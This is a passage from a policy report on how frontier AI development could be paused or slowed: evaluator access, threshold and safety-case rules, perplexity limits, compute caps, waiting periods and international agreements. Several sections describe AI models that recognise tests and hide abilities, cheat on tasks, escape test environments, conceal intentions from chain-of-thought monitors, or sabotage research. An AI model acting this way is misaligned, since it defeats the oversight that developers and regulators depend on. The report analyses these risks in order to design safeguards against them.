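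OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which helps readers see where the gaps are.

Critics say this falls far short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' remits are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants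 to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

The restriction on employees matters most for a stopping rule. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield knows that managers have relabelled a training run as "testing" to get around a halt. Under terms like Apollo's, the engineer can't discuss this privately with the evaluator unless they are on the approved list.

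Time is also short for outside investigators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site. The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

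None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a training run, internal use or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An evaluator can publish or resign, and either could embarrass a company into stopping, but the company decides whether to invite that evaluator back.

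### Amodei's case for a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. The first three would legally require what developers now do voluntarily, and the other two concern the speed of development.

The first principle would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. That timing improves on laws that take effect mainly at release. The second would require rigorous testing by government agencies or outside organisations that they license. The government could then use a defined administrative process to block any release, internal use or training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". No body in the table above has such broad power. The third would require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei wants federal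 law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield developers from lawsuits.

People who want tougher rules support much of this but doubt it would work as described. Mowshowitz thinks a required risk report could easily be gamed by xAI, Meta or Anthropic, which already keeps one framework for Californian law and another for its own decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes all three principles. But he sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. He would still rather officials made those calls than companies assessing their own products.

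Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest developers to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg said after the September essay that developers should police themselves without needing permission or a cartel. Freedom Bunker reports both objections.

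The Fable order supports the worry about officials, since a cabinet secretary stopped a product on a Friday evening without a published standard. But it's a poor argument against legislating, because he already had the power. After the order, Anthropic called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it. A statute could set a standard of proof, a deadline for giving reasons and a right of appeal. Officials could still act quickly under these rules. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, and when it lifted the order 20 months later, it published the changes each aircraft needed.

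Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is harder to dismiss. Rules that apply only to frontier developers would exempt most small companies, so the "closed club" is a smaller danger than Le Pogam suggests. Capture is more likely to happen through the licensed testers. If developers choose and pay their testers, and also buy other services from them, a tester that blocks a model risks losing a client. Amodei's principles would be stronger if the government assigned testers and collected the fees.

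### Suppliers, insurers and courts

Cloud companies could physically stop a training run faster than any regulator, because some of the chips are in their buildings. Whether they may do so depends on their contracts, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be cutting off a customer that owes them tens of billions of dollars. If CNN was right about Amazon, telling the government about a flaw is a more realistic way for a cloud company to cause a halt. Chip suppliers have less immediate power, because Nvidia could refuse to deliver next year's chips but those already installed would keep working.

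An insurer can refuse cover or make it conditional on safeguards, but that matters only if a law, lender or customer requires the developer to be insured.

Courts can order a halt to almost anything, including government action. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute separate from the Fable order. Anthropic sued in two courts. One judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to suspend it in the other case.

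A member of the public who wanted a court to halt a training run would need a legal claim against the developer. To get an order before trial, they would also have to meet the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. Heron 5's 0.5 per cent chance of disaster would probably be too low to meet that test, even with an expected cost to society of $500 billion.

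## Stopping when a model crosses a danger threshold

A court would want proof that Heron 5 was likely to cause harm, but a rule written in advance can require a halt on much weaker evidence. Most such rules use a capability threshold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed thresholds for the whole industry, though they disagreed about who should set them.

### From a harm to a halt

Larkfield could build a threshold rule for Heron in six steps.

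1. Name a harm. Larkfield chooses a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity.
2. Find the ability that would allow it, which here is breaking into a well-defended network without human help.
3. Choose a test. Larkfield sets break-ins of increasing difficulty and records the longest one that Heron completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.
4. Set a level, with a safety margin. Larkfield's experts think power networks are in danger at 40 hours, so the trigger has to be lower. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, has "pre-hazard" thresholds for this purpose and starts with cheap tests.
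5. Test at set intervals. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after it.
6. Halt unless safeguards match. If Heron reaches the trigger, training stops until Larkfield can protect the model from theft and reliably catch it attempting a break-in.

Choosing which harms to track already excludes some dangers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet those criteria. This is understandable, since a trigger needs a measurement, but it leaves out behaviour that would make the other measurements unreliable.

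### How far a model can go between tests

Suppose Heron's hacking ability doubles every four months, and Larkfield starts a six-week round of tests every three months. On 1 January, Larkfield copies the model and begins testing the copy, which manages just under 40 hours, while the original continues training. Larkfield takes the next copy on 1 April and gets the result on 13 May. By then, the model has trained for more than four months since the January copy, the last to pass, and can manage about 85 hours.

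If I is the interval between tests, T the time a test takes and D the doubling time, the model can exceed the level by a factor of up to

2^((I + T)/D)

To be sure of stopping before 40 hours, Larkfield has to divide 40 by that factor and use the answer as its trigger.

| Interval between tests | Time a test takes | Doubling time | Ability when the result arrives | Trigger needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
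| 3 months | 6 weeks | 4 months | 85 hours | 19 hours |
| 1 month | 6 weeks | 4 months | 60 hours | 26 hours |
| 1 month | 1 week | 4 months | 50 hours | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2 months | 180 hours | 9 hours |

A margin that was safe last year can therefore fail if AI speeds up research. With a doubling time of two months and a trigger of 19 hours, Heron could again reach 85 hours before anyone knew. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, partly avoided this problem by requiring tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, however long that took. Larkfield could also stop training during each test, but its chips would sit idle for nearly half the time.

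The formula assumes that abilities grow smoothly. If an ability appears suddenly, Heron could go from well below the trigger to well above the danger level between two tests, and no reasonable margin would prevent it.

### Requiring a safety case

Requiring a safety case makes stopping the default. If Larkfield's test results are ambiguous, it can continue training under a threshold rule but must stop under a safety-case rule.

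Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing AI models as well as releasing them.

Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI gives an idea of what the argument might contain. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace.

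OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover how to prevent, contain and investigate misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to stop rewarding models that cheat on tasks, have models try to escape their test environments, keep tamper-proof records, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. According to Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff also write dissents that imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.

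All three approvers work for OpenAI, and the research lead presumably wants the research to continue. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and ordinary technical staff. He thinks full adoption would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. OpenAI doesn't claim it would, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepting that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Developers therefore know which topics a safety case should cover but not how strong its argument must be.

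The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. An outsider who disagreed with a decision would have no part in the process.

### Thresholds set by an agency

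Amodei would have the state decide when developers must stop. The last of his five principles for legislation proposes two ways to slow frontier AI development. The law could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or it could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by Lifland). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers thresholds and wants an agency to set them.

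This would fix the main weakness of the companies' own frameworks, because Larkfield could not lower a level that an agency had set. It would also apply to Corvane. But Amodei, who calls the proposal an early outline, has not specified which abilities would count, how high the levels would be, or which tests the agency would use. Congress would be unwise to write test scores into a statute, because an agency could update them faster.

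The word "corresponding" is a bigger problem. If Heron 5 is twice as good at hacking as Heron 4, nobody can say what twice as much safety would be. The agency would have to list particular safeguards for each level, much as Anthropic did in its 2023 policy, and then resist requests to relax the list just before a valuable model reached one of those levels.

### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may surpass human intelligence. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

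A limit set relative to people has an advantage over one set relative to rivals, because it does not move when Corvane releases a stronger model. But it could still drift upwards, because Altman and Brockman would raise it as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow. Good AI tools make people more capable, so if the comparison includes people using those tools, every better model would justify a higher limit for the next one.

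Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman's essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The essay also gives governments no specific role. Altman conceded in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the proposal was a "high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, and it could supply some of those details.

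### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI does propose a measure for these thresholds. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and a lower number is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Converted back into a typical probability for the correct token (e^(−L), a geometric average), that is a rise from 37 per cent to 47 per cent.

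A perplexity limit would remove much of the delay in Larkfield's example, since engineers can measure perplexity during training. It might also warn of abilities nobody had thought to test. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That is a good reason to stop and examine the model before it reaches 0.70. It also means that the limit isn't tied to any particular harm, so it skips the first step of the procedure, and a developer could fairly ask why the line is at 0.70 and not 0.65.

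The measure has a serious gap, which Pachocki acknowledges. It tracks pretraining, but teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have missed most of the progress in those years. Altman and Brockman would use other tests alongside it, and those would have to measure the gains that perplexity misses.

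Comparing companies is also difficult. Microsoft could publish a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it had OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. The data come from OpenAI's internal code, so most outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores, though he suspects securities law makes this hard until the company's post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December.

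Pachocki comes closer than his colleagues to proposing a stopping rule. He wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

### What tests can still detect

All of these proposals depend on tests, and the tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score can't show how much better it has become. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, already found it difficult to create a durable benchmark. If the hardest break-in in Larkfield's test takes 50 hours, Heron will get the same score whether it can complete 60-hour break-ins or 200-hour ones. A trigger of 19 hours would still work, but Larkfield could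 not tell how far past the danger level a model had gone, or use the same test for the next threshold.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or hide what they can do. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Heron 5 is dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If the test catches only half because models recognise it, a pass reduces the chance only to 11 per cent. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend measuring how often models recognise tests and blocking work when that rate exceeds a set level.

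Ordinary use can reveal problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried out a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited use. This was a sensible response, but OpenAI learned about the danger by running the model.

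Much of the remaining evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI recommends hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders used in training, because a model penalised for admitting bad intentions may learn only to stop writing them down. Even so, Altman and Brockman say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which is why they want monitorability to be the main criterion for passing the first threshold.

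OpenAI has some alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. But Pachocki evidently does not think the current methods are enough, because he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of the milestone developers should reach before crossing the first limit.

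### Westover's argument against safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the most detailed argument against this approach. Westover criticizes a version that requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it fails. His first two objections would hold even if the auditors had a "magic box" that always identified a dangerous deployment.

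The first objection is that the rule acts too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Governments would also have little time to negotiate an international agreement if companies stopped suddenly at an unpredictable time. And rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas a company that stops now has already made a sacrifice.

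A safety margin partly addresses this. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's safety cases also cover training, so they would apply earlier than the deployment rule Westover describes. But a margin works only if developers correctly forecast the pace of progress, and Larkfield's failed when the doubling time halved. His point about coordination is harder to answer, because any genuine threshold leaves the date of the halt uncertain.

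Westover's second objection is that a company can create danger without deploying anything. Spies could steal its research methods, or a model it had judged too dangerous to release, and use them elsewhere. A threshold rule can require protection against theft, as Amodei's wording does, but that works better for models than for methods. Thieves could copy an idea for more efficient training long before any model reached the threshold, and a safety case for a single model would probably not cover that kind of theft. Westover admits that security does not settle when to pause, since stronger models might help companies protect themselves.

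Westover's third objection is that auditors will have to rely on impressions and disputed evidence, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Meanwhile, companies will press them to let a valuable model through. He expects dangerous work to continue "with a stamp of approval".

This argument depends on the pressure. If nobody can make a compelling safety case, strict auditors would reject every dangerous model, and the rule would amount to a halt. Westover also worries, though less, that a long halt could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Auditors could be too strict or too lenient, but the companies' financial interests all favor leniency. A numerical threshold is less exposed to this pressure than a safety case because auditors have less to interpret, though people can still argue over the choice of test.

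Westover would rather restrict the use of new models in AI research, or the compute used for that research, starting now. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. His colleague Lifland also prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's thresholds.

### The best case for thresholds

Under a danger threshold, a company halts only when there is evidence that its model is dangerous. Suppose again that Heron 5 has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, and that a six-month halt would cost Larkfield and its customers $12 billion. An automatic halt would cost the full $12 billion whether or not the model was dangerous. A threshold with a perfect test would stop the same dangerous models at an average cost of $2.4 billion, because it would cause a halt only one time in five. A company that would fight the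 automatic halt might accept the threshold, and its managers could show investors the test result that made them stop.

Staff also know what to work on during a halt triggered by a threshold. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its researchers knew which systems they had to secure before work could resume. If a halt began on a fixed date instead, staff might not know what to work on.

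The case for an automatic halt is stronger when tests are poor. If Larkfield's test misses half of dangerous models, the threshold costs $1.2 billion on average but leaves a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous model goes ahead. The automatic halt costs $10.8 billion more. If six months is long enough to make the model safe, the halt is worth the extra money when a missed model would do more than $108 billion of harm on average. A chance of about one in a thousand that a missed model causes a $100 trillion disaster is enough to meet that condition.

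Thresholds are therefore easiest to defend for abilities that testers can measure well before they become catastrophic, such as breaking into networks. They are much weaker against a model that conceals its intentions, because such a model can partly control the evidence through its behavior. In August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. Treating serious doubt as crossing the threshold in this way is a partial remedy. Under that rule, worse tests would lead to more halts, and thresholds would come closer to disrupting development as much as automatic stops do.

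## Limits on computing power and on the speed of development

Larkfield's managers could argue for months over whether Heron 5 had passed a safety test. A rule based on a number of chips or days would leave them less to argue about, because it would apply whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous.

### A cap on the share of chips used for capability research

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, published a detailed plan for a compute cap on 18 November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each developer log every job on its chips, including details such as the user, chip type, time and model. The developer would convert the hours each job used into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The developer would publish the totals,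 and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean call this a verified compute allocation disclosure.

The disclosure limits nothing by itself, but it makes a cap enforceable. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary developer (their percentages do not quite add up to 100):

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
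| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research loses about 70 per cent of its chips but a smaller share of its speed. In Gan's equation for capability growth, with ε at one half, speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so it falls to √(19/64), or 54 per cent, of its previous level. Customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before, which would partly offset the loss for a company with more demand than its chips can meet.

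The cap limits research's share of Larkfield's compute, but the total keeps growing. If Larkfield's chips double every six months, as Gan assumes, 19 per cent of the new total will equal 64 per cent of the original total after about ten and a half months. Anyone who wants to keep research compute down would have to cap the amount of compute itself.

The weak point is deciding which jobs count as capability work. Larsen and Dean include any job with a capability benefit, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that they have no precise definition. A company could also hide capability work among its sales. Larkfield might sell an outside firm access to Heron 4, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes banning developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

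That post suggests reserving 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publishing that research's code and results. Auditors would then have less need to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a company that did capability research on those chips would have to publish results its rivals could use. But researchers may avoid experimenting on their best production code if they have to publish it. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and adjust the publication rules before raising it.

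A cap is harder for officials to abuse than a judgement about risk, since it applies equally to every frontier developer. But the group concedes that a constant cap provides most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety research.

### Who should give up chips for safety

Larsen and Dean take chips from capability research and give most of them to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety research should use chips from capability research or from customers. The developer in Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that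 dominates top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. These figures are forecasters' judgements, taken from an AI Futures example.

Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking them from capability research harms customers later by delaying both better models and the point when research no longer needs its chips. Which source does less harm depends on how many research chips can then switch to serving customers. In Gan's baseline, taking chips from customers does less harm if they would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of the compute. Below that share, some chips should come from capability research too. Customers would end up with 95 per cent if every research chip could switch, and 45 per cent if none could.

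The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent if customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the 18 months and the developer concentrates the extra safety work early, so that the knowledge protects against more of what follows. When the initial danger is lower, the chance falls from 25 to 14 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one percentage point more.

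The apparent case against compute caps no longer holds if capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute at the start. Slowing that research is then the less harmful option, even if all its chips could later serve customers. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical developer is right at that threshold. Gan also cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though some of that was for safety and internal use. A regulator willing to accept a larger loss of service should also take more from capability research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

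The model has only one developer and represents its rivals by capping any delay at 12 months. Even after the improvement, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario is about one in two. Gan's result is useful for deciding who should pay for safety research, but it is not a plan that makes development safe.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially. He says he is looking for a principled line between full recursive self-improvement and the mundane ways developers have used AI for years, such as writing code to filter data.

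Researchers don't stop during the wait, because they can use the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress. With a wait of 14 days and a model that makes research one and a half times as fast, the cost is just under five days. If the new model is no better at research, the wait costs nothing. If it is ten times better, the wait costs nearly 13 days. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when models are speeding up research the most. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose the rule. The wait also postpones the moment when a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

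In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, but if each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, the formula gives a total delay of only four weeks.

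Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work. The exemption is reasonable because people cannot test a model without using it, and a stronger model may find security flaws that an older one missed. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of the jobs that used the new model.

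A developer can abuse the exemption without lying. Suppose Larkfield finishes Heron 5 on 1 March, and the next day a team asks the model to design programming exercises on which models can't cheat. The team correctly calls this alignment work. But a model that can't cheat on programming exercises has to learn to program, so the same exercises make Heron 6 more capable. Larkfield could also count the 14 days from the end of pretraining, so that the wait runs out during post-training. Or it could improve Heron in small steps, none large enough to count as a new frontier model.

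The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. One alternative is to allow AI-assisted safety research only on the chips whose results the company must publish. The group's waiting period is also much longer, since developers could use a model in research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

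A waiting period ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. This makes the rule easy to understand and hard for managers to reinterpret. But Larkfield could discover on day 13 that Heron 5 deceives its testers and still be free to use it on day 15, unless another rule prevented it.

### How much delay each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several measures would delay particular milestones. The last row comes from Larsen and Dean, and the others come from Lifland.

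| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
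| 15 per cent cap on capability compute from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion", very rapid progress driven by AI research | About a year |

The delay in the first row is surprisingly short because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research. Staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when the run begins. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the modeled one.

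Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60 to 90-day wait, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day figures, he assumes that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Larsen and Dean call the year a rough estimate. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

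Gan's equation offers a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay. If the final stretch takes 18 months at full speed and chips double every six months, cutting the research share from 64 to 15 per cent throughout would extend it to 27 months, a delay of nine months. The two figures are close, but Gan built the scenario on AI Futures' own example, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

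*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. If chips kept multiplying as before, a one-off cut in the share of compute used for research, such as a cap might impose, would set progress back once but leave its later growth rate unchanged. However, the model assumes that AI research cannot accelerate without more chips, and the AI Futures Project worries most that it could.

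### International halts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted the most restrictive of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt would begin when the agreement took effect and would not depend on a test result.

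The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

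Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the monitoring level and two years to reach the banned level. A cheater would therefore need either a long time or many more chips, which inspectors could look for.

Governments would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether they were running old models or training new ones. Because better methods can get more capability from the same computation, the agreement would also ban some AI research. The ban addresses the kind of gap that multiple-warhead missiles exposed in the 1972 launcher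 freeze, but it is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, with no chips for inspectors to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to verify it.

The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so those two governments would probably decide when that condition was met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and that the plan would mean giving up the American lead and some of AI's benefits. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

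The AI Futures Project's international proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would slow AI development and let it continue when there was a strong case that the next step was safe. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether it should begin today. Plan A would make all AI research public and modify data centres so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Outside assessors would help decide what could go ahead, much as they would under the safety-case rules that companies might face domestically.

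Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for either agreement, and then negotiate with China. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Any of these agreements would depend on inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that their political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell who is complying. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries would need far more trust in each other, or far more fear of going without an agreement, to allow inspectors into each other's data centres.

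### Would China overtake?

Opponents of a domestic limit say that Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead. Amodei, who shares part of this worry, wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over companies in authoritarian states allows. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how Chinese companies make progress.

ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, based mainly on release dates, but suspects the true gap is about two months longer because American companies hold back their best models. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. Ways of following include distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), buying older training data cheaply, and copying methods already proven by American laboratories. ChinaTalk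 compares this to cycling in another rider's slipstream, which implies that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would catch up but then lose the advantage of following.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely. These figures imply that Chinese developers working alone would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only around six months.

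The US lead in chips strengthens the case for slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack thinks the American company would progress about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one at equal capability.

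Suppose both companies use 64 per cent of their chips for capability research, and the American one cuts its share to 19 per cent. It would still have 1.04 times as much research compute as its rival (3.5 × 19/64), so they would advance at about the same speed and the American company would keep its lead. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would have 0.82 times as much and, by the square-root rule, would advance about 9 per cent more slowly. Over a year, it would lose roughly one month of its lead.

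These calculations assume that the United States keeps its 3.5-to-one advantage in compute. Parrack considers two scenarios that could remove it, one in which China pools its companies' chips while American companies keep theirs separate, and one in which export controls fail. Other estimates are more favourable to the United States. ChinaTalk cites one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.

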